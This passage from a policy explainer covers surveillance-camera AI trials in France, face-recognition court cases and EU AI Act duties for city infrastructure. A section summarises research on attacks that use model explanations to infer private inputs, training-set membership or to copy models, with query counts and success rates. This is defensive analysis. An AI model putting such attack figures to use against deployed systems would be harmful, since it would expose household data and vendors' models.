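| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |

The last column is so low partly because a correct detection may not be useful. For example, an alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks correctly identifies someone in a forbidden area. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those concerned cleaning equipment. Only 21 alerts, or 8% of the total, were relevant to security. RATP also attributes the low number of cases passed to its control centre to the many staff already on site.

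Many of the errors had simple visual causes. A person standing on a platform could appear to be on the tracks because their head and torso overlapped the tracks in the flat image. Reflections, puddles and station furniture triggered object alerts, and so did people sitting still, including homeless people. At an Olympic site east of Paris, insects and branches moving in the wind set off intrusion alerts. In Cannes, the weapon detector reacted to people scratching their noses.

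An outline around the suspicious shape would have made most of these mistakes obvious, but neither product showed one during operation. Operators saw the image and the type of event, but only the staff calibrating the system could see which person or object had triggered the alert. The Comité d'évaluation thought marking the trigger might have made alerts easier to check and false ones easier to understand.

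RATP was interested in the outlines, while SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without influence from the software. SNCF's concern is reasonable, since a human check adds little if the operator just agrees with the software. However, an outline shows only where to look, so it is less likely to sway an operator than a label such as "92% certain", and it saves searching a crowded picture. The trial did not show whether outlines help or bias operators, because no operator worked with them. A city could test this by giving outlines to only some operators, then comparing how quickly each group dismisses false alerts and how many real events it misses.

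Too many alerts can also prevent staff from checking each one properly. During the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required sending anyone out, and almost a third went unhandled. The city later raised the alert thresholds, chose better-placed cameras and added a log of how staff dealt with each alert. Staff then found the system much more manageable, though it still made many errors. Police responded to one weapon alert at the Christmas market and found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

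The biggest gap in the evidence is how many events the software missed. Counting them requires people to watch the same footage, and the users rarely did so. At the site east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols entering the monitored area. The police checked for others only after the committee asked, and found none. The committee also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a closed area, and see whether an alert followed.

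Without such tests, a low number of false alerts is little evidence that the software works. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. That meant no false alarms, but nobody knows whether the software would have detected a real stampede. Similarly, in the watchlist example, you can't tell from the number of false alerts whether the detection rate is 90% or 10%.

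France has extended the use of the software without filling this gap. The Sénat concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. The trial ended on 31 March 2025. The following month, the Constitutional Council rejected an extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, according to La Quadrature du Net's (2025) submission to the Council in a later case. K/Bidi, Faucillon and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° 78*, then tried to block a renewal lasting until the end of 2027, but the National Assembly voted the amendment down.

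The 2026 law runs until 2030 and allows the software near buildings and public places at particular risk, not just at events. Authorizations can last three months and can be renewed while the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net notes that the evaluation committee may or may not continue. The committee found that short events left too little time to calibrate the cameras. Longer use would allow better testing, but only if somebody is assigned to count what the software misses.

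### Bridges and the bias nobody could check

In Britain, South Wales Police themselves lacked information about their face-matching software, AFR Locate. Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, counts 70 deployments by the force. The software had scanned Edward Bridges's face twice, including at a protest, and he challenged its use in court. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

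The appeal succeeded on three of five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). The police lacked a proper legal basis for interfering with privacy, since they had no clear guidance on where to use the system or whom to put on a watchlist. As a result, their data protection assessment was inadequate. They had also not done all they reasonably could, as British equality law requires, to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

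Commercial confidentiality was one obstacle to that check. An expert witness, Dr Jain, said the police couldn't assess whether the training data were biased without details of the data, which the manufacturer would not release. The Court of Appeal criticized the police for never trying to find out, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. The court did not decide that question itself.

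The police could see who had triggered false alerts, but because faces were deleted to protect privacy, they had no record of everyone the cameras had scanned. Suppose 6 of 10 false alerts concern women. If 60% of passers-by were women, the false-alert rate was the same for both sexes. If only 30% were, the rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men. The Court of Appeal accepted that most of the data were gone, but held that the software might still have an inbuilt bias "which needs to be tested".

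A police force can run such a test without seeing the vendor's code or training data. It can recruit volunteers from different groups, have them walk past the cameras and count the false alerts, but it needs many volunteers to show that false alerts are rare. If the software raises no false alerts for 30,000 people in a group, the force can be about 95% confident that the true rate for that group is below 1 in 10,000. With 300 people and no false alerts, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Comparing stored photos in bulk costs less, but reveals less about how the software performs in poor light and moving crowds.

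The ruling did not end police face recognition. Professional Security reports that the court had no clear evidence of bias, and that the national police lead for the technology saw nothing in the judgment that fundamentally undermined its use. The ruling mainly affects who has to investigate possible bias. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) places it in a broader trend of courts making governments, not the public, responsible for testing algorithms that may discriminate. A city that buys software it isn't allowed to test would therefore have trouble using the vendor's secrecy as an excuse.

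### Arteaga and what a defendant may see

Francisco Arteaga became the prime suspect in a 2019 armed robbery of a phone shop in New Jersey after face recognition software matched a mugshot to grainy camera footage. Arteaga denied involvement and claimed never to have been to the state, and police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). The trial judge refused Arteaga's request for details of the search, but Judge Mawla (2023), writing for the state's appeal court, reversed that decision.

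The court granted all thirteen items on Arteaga's list, from the software's name and error rates to its source code. In a declaration supporting the request, an expert argued that nobody could judge how reliable the result was without understanding the model, its training data and its performance on images of the relevant kind.

Other defendants then asked for the same thirteen items. One was Tybear Miles, charged with a murder in Jersey City in 2021. A police informant had recognized a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and given police an Instagram name. An officer ran the Instagram profile photo through a face search, which returned Miles among other candidates. The officer later showed the informant a mugshot of Miles, and the informant said it was the same man. No footage captured the shooting, and no witness identified Miles as the shooter.

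The prosecution had handed over results that appeared to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth of ten in one, and five different pictures of Miles took the first five places in the other. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court declined to apply Arteaga's list automatically but ordered the State to disclose most of the basic information.

| Information | Decision in *Miles* | What the defence can check with it |
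|---|---|---|
| Software's name, maker, version and public error rates | Disclose | Whether independent tests cover this version |
| The photo searched and any edited copies | Disclose | Whether poor quality or editing affected the result |
| Matching photos, and the scale of the scores | Disclose | Who else resembled the man, and how closely |
| Details of the database and the person who ran the search | Disclose | Whether the right man could have been found, and how well trained the searcher was |
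| Source code and other trade secrets | Not yet | How the software processes images |

The State first has to show good cause for keeping trade secrets from the defence. The defendant then has to show a particular need for them, and a judge considers, among other things, whether an expert supports the request and whether a protective order could keep the information confidential. The trial judge in Miles's case skipped this step.

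Police argue for limited disclosure on the grounds that the search was only a lead. The State of New Jersey argued that the informant's information would have led officers to Miles's sister, former girlfriend and another local man anyway, and that none of the three saw photos from the face search. Prosecutors did not plan to use the search at trial. The police chiefs' association, NJSACOP (2025), also called the search's role minimal and objected to handing over source code. The state's attorney general accepted that basic information about a search should be available, but wanted defendants to show a strong need before seeing how the software works internally.

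The defence replied that a lead determines whom the police investigate. The informant confirmed the mugshot only after the search, and the other candidates on the list might point to a different suspect. EPIC (2025), from civil-liberties groups, added that accuracy varies substantially between systems, that each search carries its own risk of error and that such errors have led to numerous wrongful arrests. The court largely accepted the argument about the investigation. It held that the information could help Miles challenge the witnesses' identifications, question the police work and suggest that someone else was guilty.

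The defence has the stronger argument on basic information. The candidate list, the searched photo and the software version are easy to produce, and without them nobody can tell a strong match from a weak one. In Miles's case, the State Police found no record of a request, and the public defender's office told the court that it was unclear where the results had come from. No trade secret prevented the police from recording which system they had used.

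The police have a better case for withholding source code. In a neural network, the similarity score depends mainly on the learned weights, so the code alone wouldn't show why two faces scored highly. Arteaga's list also included the facial measurements the software used and the weight given to each, which a system based on embeddings may not have. Miles's own lawyer told the judges, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." A working copy of the same software version would probably be more useful, because an expert could run the Instagram photo again, try other photos of similar quality and count how often the software ranked the wrong person first.

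## Personal data and security risks of giving explanations

A court can order an expert who examines face-matching software to keep the details confidential, but a city that puts explanations on a customer website has much less control over who reads them and what they infer. A forecast that a home will use 2 kilowatts at seven in the evening reveals little about the people who live there, but an explanation that attributes 1.2 of those kilowatts to the oven suggests that somebody cooks at that hour.

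### Household routines and other private inputs

Electricity readings are sensitive even without an explanation. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists what researchers think a home's electricity use can reveal, including habits, employment status, and illness or disability. Smart meters typically take a reading every 15 minutes, and *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025) points out that more frequent readings reveal more about when people are at home.

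In *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the same routines in explanations. They trained neural networks to forecast the hourly consumption of three British homes from sensors on individual appliances. The ordinary model's SHAP scores showed strong, repeated evening patterns for the kettle, fridge-freezer and television. The team measured how concentrated and how similar the scores were, but didn't test whether anyone could infer a household's routine from them. An ordinary smart meter measures only the whole home's consumption, so a utility's explanations would usually score past hours and the weather rather than individual appliances.

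A reader can sometimes work out the inputs from an explanation's scores. If the model is linear and inputs are replaced independently, anyone who knows an input's weight and average can calculate the input exactly from its score. Complex models allow only estimates, but these can be close. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) reports a test with personal income data and a neural network on Google's cloud service. On a scale from 0 to 1, inputs reconstructed from Shapley values were off by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.193 for informed guesses. LIME scores revealed much less, with an average error of 0.188. A utility that removes meter readings from an explanation may therefore still disclose them through the scores.

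Removing a sensitive input from the model doesn't always help either. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, describes work by Duddu and Boutet in which explanations revealed people's race or sex even though the model had never received that information, because other inputs were related closely enough to reveal it.

### Training records, copied models and weak points

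An explanation can also help someone find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference. If a utility trained a model only on customers in debt, learning that a household was in the data would reveal the debt. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that some kinds of feature attribution leak a significant amount of this information.

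*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih et al., 2026) measured how much 15 explanation methods reveal about the training data of image classifiers. For a model trained on photos of traffic signs, an attacker could use SHAP scores to identify 28.83% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. Photos of traffic signs are not personal data, but a model trained on faces might leak in the same way. The 28.83% figure is close to a worst case, because the simulated attacker already had some of the training images and the team reported the best of 20 attempts. On a set of everyday photos, the share was about 5%, whether or not the attacker had any of the training images.

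A model's forecasts can reveal whose data it was trained on, even when no explanation is given. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) could often tell perfectly from a model's forecasts whether a given person's brain recordings had been used to train it. Their attacks worked less well on Portuguese electricity data, partly because customers' daily routines overlap. The paper calls these customers households, but it kept only those using tens of kilowatts or more on average. They were probably businesses, so a single home may be easier or harder to recognize.

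To judge the harm an explanation does, researchers have to compare the same attack with and without it, but Oksuz and colleagues note that many studies change other things at the same time. In one comparison they cite, also on brain recordings, counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of guesses about whether a record was in the model's training data from 58% to 77%.

Explanations also make a model easier to copy. Oksuz and colleagues report that copying a small image classifier to 95% accuracy took 1,000 queries when the model returned only labels, but 10 when it also returned its exact sensitivity to each pixel. A larger image model took 2.5 million queries with explanations, compared with 20 million without. A copy exposes the vendor's trade secret and lets an attacker look for the model's mistakes without anyone noticing.

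For a utility, the most worrying disclosure may be a weak point in the network. If a leak detector's explanations repeatedly attribute its results almost entirely to one pressure sensor, that information helps a maintenance engineer protect the sensor but also helps a saboteur disable it. Oksuz and colleagues' review covers attacks on models and data, not pipes or cables, so it doesn't measure this risk.

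### Coarser explanations and restricted access

A city can reduce leakage of training data by giving less detailed explanations. SHAP for images scores segments of the picture, and using fewer, larger segments leaks less but also explains less. Ben Hmida and colleagues adjusted the segments and cut the share of traffic-sign training images that an attacker could identify from 28.83% to 0.29%. They report almost no loss of usefulness, which they measured by how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An explanation that never changed would score perfectly on this measure even if it were wrong, so the result doesn't show that the coarser explanations are still faithful.

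Making an explanation less detailed doesn't always reduce how much personal data it leaks. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* found that rounding each score in an explanation to one of 5, 10 or 20 values barely hindered an attacker who had data on similar people. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that better explanations tend to leak more. Oksuz and colleagues reject this as a general rule, arguing that leakage depends on whether the explanation preserves the particular information an attacker needs.

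Grouping households is another way to remove detail. *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* found that grouped data remained useful for forecasting. Publishers sometimes have to delete data as well. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) leaves out the whole year in which a home installed solar panels, because the installation date could have identified the building. This removes the months that researchers most need to study how new panels change demand.

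Different roles need different amounts of detail. A water engineer needs the score for each sensor, a control-room operator needs the sensor behind the current alert, and a resident needs only the explanation for their own home. Limiting each role to the detail it needs protects stored explanations, and logs kept to explain decisions later, only if the city also encrypts them, records who opens them and deletes them when they are no longer needed. A log of one home's meter readings is more sensitive than a log of vehicle counts at a junction, which is fairly harmless.

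Query limits slow down attempts to copy the model, but an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. Switching off explanations doesn't stop every attack either, because an attacker can sometimes approximate the explanations from the model's ordinary outputs.

Computing explanations on a device in the home keeps the detailed scores there. The hardware doesn't have to be expensive, as the Raspberry Pi in the South African apple store showed. However, a grid operator trying to understand an evening peak needs some information from many homes at once.

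Households can also disguise their consumption by charging and discharging a battery. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) proposes software that controls the battery to mislead anyone trying to identify appliances. According to the paper, the same technique could hide energy theft from the utility, and widespread use could affect demand forecasting.

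### Adding noise to a meter explanation

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $R$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=1$, changing one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

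A common way to achieve this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. The scale of the noise is

$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result. The standard deviation is $\sqrt2\,b$.

Suppose an explanation attributes 0.4 kilowatts of a home's forecast to electric heating, and one record can change that figure by at most 0.5 kilowatts. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise has a scale of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 kilowatts, which is more than the attribution itself. The published figure would be negative 22% of the time, wrongly suggesting that heating had lowered the forecast.

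| Privacy budget ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of the wrong sign | Most that one record can multiply a result's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1 kW | 46% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 22% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.14 kW | 1% | 148 |

Averaging over many homes reduces the noise. If 50 homes each add their own noise at $\varepsilon=1$, the standard deviation of the noise in their average is 0.7 divided by the square root of 50, or about 0.1 kilowatts. An average attribution of 0.4 kilowatts would then be distinguishable from the noise, although no single home's figure would be.

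Someone could also average repeated answers from one home. If the home's device answered the same question 50 times with fresh noise, the standard deviation of the average would again be 0.1 kilowatts. Privacy budgets add up, so the 50 answers together would have an $\varepsilon$ of 50, which gives almost no protection. The device therefore has to track the total $\varepsilon$ and stop answering when it reaches a limit.

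A city must also decide whose data the noise should protect. Differentially private training adds noise while the model learns, which protects the people in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that it doesn't automatically protect a new customer whose forecast the utility explains. In the three homes Sharma and colleagues studied, this kind of training hid some but not all of the appliance patterns.

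### HXAI: noise for the operator, none for the household

Karras and colleagues found that only a minority of studies of explainable AI in connected devices measure how much protecting privacy reduces usefulness. In *HXAI*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure this for an energy system that combines local computing, tiered access and noise.

In their design, each home has a secure device that forecasts demand and computes SHAP scores for the appliances. The household sees its own scores without noise. Each home adds Laplace noise to its summary, and the grid operator receives only the zone's total of these noisy summaries. An agreement sets out which queries the operator may make. General queries cover zone-wide trends and the main types of appliance, while specific queries cover appliance-level detail and use more of the privacy budget. When a household's budget runs out, its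 device blocks further queries. In a simulation, specific queries scored 83% for usefulness and general ones 67%.

The team tested the explanations on three public datasets: appliance energy use, household power and hourly bicycle rentals. The two electricity datasets each come from a single home, so they can't show how explanations from real neighbours combine. Values of $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.1 to 20. The table gives the best results for each dataset, where 1 is a perfect match with the noise-free explanation.

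| Dataset and method | Overall similarity of the scores | Agreement on the ranking of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy, HXAI | 0.9999 | 0.9991 |
| Bicycle rentals, HXAI | 0.9999 | 0.9854 |
| Household power, HXAI | 0.9908 | 0.4162 |
| Appliance energy, noise added centrally | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Household power, noise added centrally | 0.74 | 0.17 |

HXAI did much better than adding noise centrally, but the paper doesn't state which $\varepsilon$ produced these results. Since explanations improve as $\varepsilon$ rises, the near-perfect scores probably come from settings with weak privacy. The household power result also qualifies the paper's claim that HXAI preserves the ranking of inputs. A few large scores can keep the overall similarity high while the smaller ones change rank, so an operator could probably trust the leading causes of a peak but not the order of the rest.

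The team then simulated 50 homes with seven appliances each, observed at 100 points in time. In one simulated negotiation, a household first offered an $\varepsilon$ of 0.16, which made its explanation too noisy to be much use to the energy provider. The household settled on 6.73 and might expect a discount or a better tariff in return. Changing one record can make a result at most 1.2 times as likely at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.16, and at most about 840 times as likely at 6.73.

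Even that limit covers only a single point in time, so HXAI protects a single event better than a routine. If a household runs its washing machine every Tuesday evening and this affects ten readings, the guarantee for the routine weakens to ten times the stated $\varepsilon$.

Nobody has tested HXAI in real homes. Sengupta and colleagues ran the simulation on a laptop and describe it as a feasibility demonstration. They assume that the secure device works as intended and do not analyze attacks on its hardware. They also simulated a discount that led 20 of the 50 homes to replace their washing machines, after which peak electricity prices fell. This illustrates how an operator might use the explanations, but it does not test real customers' responses.

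### The utilities' case for secrecy

Adding noise to data can hide one home among many, but it can't hide a substation that everyone depends on. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) calls the electric grid a prime target for cyber threats and cites the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. An explanation of a grid controller could show which line would overload others if it failed, and several individually harmless explanations could together map the network's weak points. These are harder to fix than a leaked password, which a utility can change within minutes, because rebuilding a substation takes years. Residents also gain little from knowing which sensor matters most.

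One argument against secrecy is that it hides faults from people who could get them fixed. Experts noticed the cars stranded at a simulated junction because they could inspect the controller's explanations. South Wales Police couldn't examine the training data of their face-matching software because the manufacturer withheld the details. Outsiders can't tell whether a utility is withholding information because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. Secrecy inside the organization can also weaken security, because explanations are one of the tools for diagnosing attacks, according to Zografopoulos and colleagues.

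The utilities have the stronger case for withholding sensor locations, individual weak points and live explanations of grid control. Their case is weak for error rates, a system's purpose and past test results, which help residents far more than attackers. For example, an attacker couldn't use the percentage of leaks missed across the whole city to work out where to damage a pipe.

A city can avoid much of the conflict between explaining its AI systems and protecting personal data and security by letting an auditor see more than it publishes. The EU AI Act also keeps infrastructure systems out of its public database. A city could divide the material between auditors and the public as follows.

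| Material | Auditor, under confidentiality | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, types of input and person responsible | Everything | Everything |
| False alarms and missed events | Figures for each site | Totals for the city |
| Explanations for individual homes | A sample without names or addresses | Averages over many homes, with noise |
| Sensor locations and scores | Everything | Types of sensor only |
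| The model | A working copy to test | A description and test results |
| Faults | Full details immediately | A description once repaired |

Confidential access creates a risk too, because sensor scores on an auditor's laptop are as useful to a thief as the utility's own files. The auditor can reduce this risk by working on the utility's premises and taking away only the findings. The auditor should publish how many tests they ran, how many the system failed and what the utility refused to show, so that the public can judge the findings. A repair deadline would stop the utility from keeping a fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

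## What the EU AI Act requires for city infrastructure

A utility can choose to show its models to an auditor, but in the European Union the AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. For traffic, water and energy systems, the information goes mostly to the organization that runs the system, and residents get very little.

The Act assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a city buys a signal controller, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer, but a city that builds its own controller is both.

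Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Point 1 covers biometrics, including face matching.

### What the provider owes the city

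Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. For example, Kwesiga and colleagues' signal controller performed worse in traffic very different from the pattern it was trained on. A vendor that knew of such a weakness would have to tell the city, and an engineer could then watch the junction more closely during a road closure or a football match.

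The wording on explanations is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a controller computes SHAP scores, the vendor has to describe that function. If it has no such function, the vendor could argue that it has nothing to describe, provided the city can interpret the output in some other way. Article 13 doesn't prescribe an explanation method, a minimum level of faithfulness or a time limit.

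Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. SNCF had a similar worry when it preferred that its staff analyse camera images without outlines drawn by the software.

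These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Nobody could approve each decision of a traffic signal controller that runs simulations ten times a second, as San Anselmo's does. Oversight would more plausibly mean monitoring queues over several minutes and switching the junction to a fixed timetable if they grew for no clear reason. The stop function must leave the system in a safe state, so it couldn't just turn off the lights.

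The city has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and the vendor must do the same for any logs the vendor controls.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation, but not necessarily the inputs and model version behind every decision. A compliant log may therefore lack the details needed to explain a particular red light. A driver who complained after seven months might also find that the city had already deleted the log.

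### What an affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer has made a decision based on the system's output, the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

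Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision rather than of the model. If police arrested someone after a face match, they might satisfy it by explaining that the software produced a lead, an officer compared the photos, and a witness then identified the suspect. The article doesn't mention feature attribution or any other technical method.

Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, so it gives residents no right to an explanation from the high-risk systems that manage traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity. Most decisions by these systems wouldn't meet the article's other conditions anyway. For example, waiting twenty more seconds at a red light has no legal effect and seldom affects anyone significantly. But if a grid operator used AI to decide which district to disconnect during a shortage, the decision could threaten the life of a resident who depended on a ventilator at home.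 That resident still couldn't use Article 86 to ask why the operator chose their district.

Two other articles contain the same exclusion. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, and how people can complain. Infrastructure systems, which fall under point 2, are exempt. Article 49 requires providers and public authorities to register Annex III systems in an EU database, but infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 49* shows. The article doesn't specify whether those registers must be public.

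The 2026 amendments kept all three exclusions. They let deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their Article 27 assessment, but didn't extend the Article 27 assessment to infrastructure. They didn't change Articles 49 or 86.

Residents still have some indirect protection. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation through that authority when their work requires it. An equality body could use these documents to investigate whether a city's traffic signals consistently delayed traffic from one neighbourhood, although the residents would not see them.

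Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions related to them, with no exception for infrastructure. It is unclear whether decisions about signal timing are "related to" individual drivers. Even if they are, a notice at the junction would only tell drivers that AI controls the lights, without explaining why a light is red.

### The Commission's test for infrastructure

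All these rules depend on which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, sets three conditions for a system to fall under point 2. The system must be a safety component, it must be used to manage and operate the listed infrastructure, and the organization using it must be a designated critical entity.

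According to the draft, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. It can do this by detecting danger, preventing or limiting harm, identifying essential maintenance, or supervising another safety system. Software used only to improve efficiency, reduce costs, or provide cybersecurity doesn't count. The draft applies the test to the following examples.

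| Infrastructure | High-risk if a critical entity uses it | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without directly triggering changes |
| Water | Pressure sensing in water networks; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance where separate safety systems keep working |
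| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown; cameras guarding a site's perimeter | Forecasting demand; warning operators of likely outages |

Demand forecasting is outside the category because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. A utility that buys a forecasting model such as SHAPformer would therefore not be entitled to information under Article 13, even if its planners rely heavily on the forecasts.

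The third condition comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law under which each member state identifies the organizations that provide essential services. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the same AI system is outside point 2 if the organization using it has not been identified in this way.

Many cities may lack that status. For road traffic, the draft excludes public bodies unless traffic management is an essential part of their general activity. A specialist road agency could easily meet this condition. A city council that also runs schools, parks and waste collection might not, and the draft doesn't specify the cutoff.

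The condition also creates a problem for vendors. They must classify a product before they sell it, but the classification depends on whether the buyer is a critical entity, which the buyer doesn't have to disclose. The European Commission suggests that a critical entity can demand compliance in its tender without revealing its status. Vendors may also choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer. Keeping the buyer's status secret protects information about critical sites, but a buyer who doesn't know to ask for compliance could receive a product without the documentation required for high-risk systems.

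### Borderline cases

The draft's examples of anomaly detection on power grids are hard to reconcile. A detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage is not, even though operators may respond by switching loads. The draft's reasons are that the warning is one precaution among several and that the system doesn't act by itself. Elsewhere in the draft, however, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III, and a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to check the output.

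A water utility's leak detector may or may not be high-risk. It resembles the pressure sensor, which is high-risk, but it also resembles the outage warning, because staff review each alert and decide whether to send a crew. If the detector is high-risk, the vendor must tell the utility how accurate it is and what could make it miss a leak. Otherwise, the utility has to get that information through the contract.

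The law has also changed since the draft appeared. Under the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for efficiency, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety are generally not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

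That last rule could cover systems that the draft leaves out, such as one that forecasts grid imbalances for the next 15 minutes. The European Commission accepts that an error in this forecast could affect the grid's stability and the electricity supply, but classes the system as not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. Under the amended Act, a lawyer could argue that the system's failure would endanger people. A grid operator could reply that reserves and other safeguards are there to prevent a bad forecast from causing a blackout. The final guidelines need to settle how direct the danger has to be.

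As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published the final version of those guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges.

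### One junction under three designs

Suppose a city wants to use AI at a busy junction. In the first design, software predicts queues and shows them on a dashboard, and an engineer decides whether to change the signal timings. This system is not high-risk because it resembles the draft's example of traffic analysis that doesn't directly trigger changes. Google's Green Light, which suggests timings to city engineers, probably isn't high-risk either.

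The dashboard's vendor has no duties under Articles 13 and 14, and the city has none under Article 26. Both must still take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with the system. Since July 2026, this duty has required no specific level of knowledge, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An engineer could therefore receive a forecast without an explanation of when the system tends to be wrong.

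In the second design, AI changes the lights automatically, and the road agency that runs them is a designated critical entity. These signals match the draft's example of a high-risk system. The vendor must supply instructions, oversight functions and logging, and the agency must assign trained people to oversee the signals. Article 86 doesn't entitle drivers to an explanation.

The high-risk classification seems the better reading even when separate software prevents conflicting green lights. A vendor could argue that its controller then only reduces delay, and the draft does allow for backup systems that prevent harm. But in another example, of signals that communicate with road users, the European Commission points out that a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances, which could happen even if the signals never showed conflicting greens.

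A separate AI model that counts vehicles in camera footage for the signals probably belongs to the same high-risk system. The draft requires providers to assess split systems as a whole, so that nobody can avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts. The city could then expect information about both models, including the counting model, which might mistake a parked van for a queue.

In the third design, a body that isn't a critical entity runs the same signals. Under the draft, the signals are not high-risk, although the software, the traffic and the possible accidents are identical. The operator is entitled to the information required by Article 13 only if its contract provides for it. Drivers still have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

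A city could also move from the first design to the second without buying a new product, by connecting the dashboard to the lights. This would change the system's purpose and could make the city the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor would have to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified in advance that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

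### A police camera at the same junction

Different rules apply if police use face matching on footage from the junction. The Act bans live face matching by police in public places, with narrow exceptions, but police can search recorded footage for a suspect. Such a search is high-risk under point 1 of Annex III, whether or not the police force is a critical entity.

Police must request authorization beforehand or within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence, so a search like the one that produced Tybear Miles's name might not need authorization. Police can't search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They also can't base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the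 software's output.

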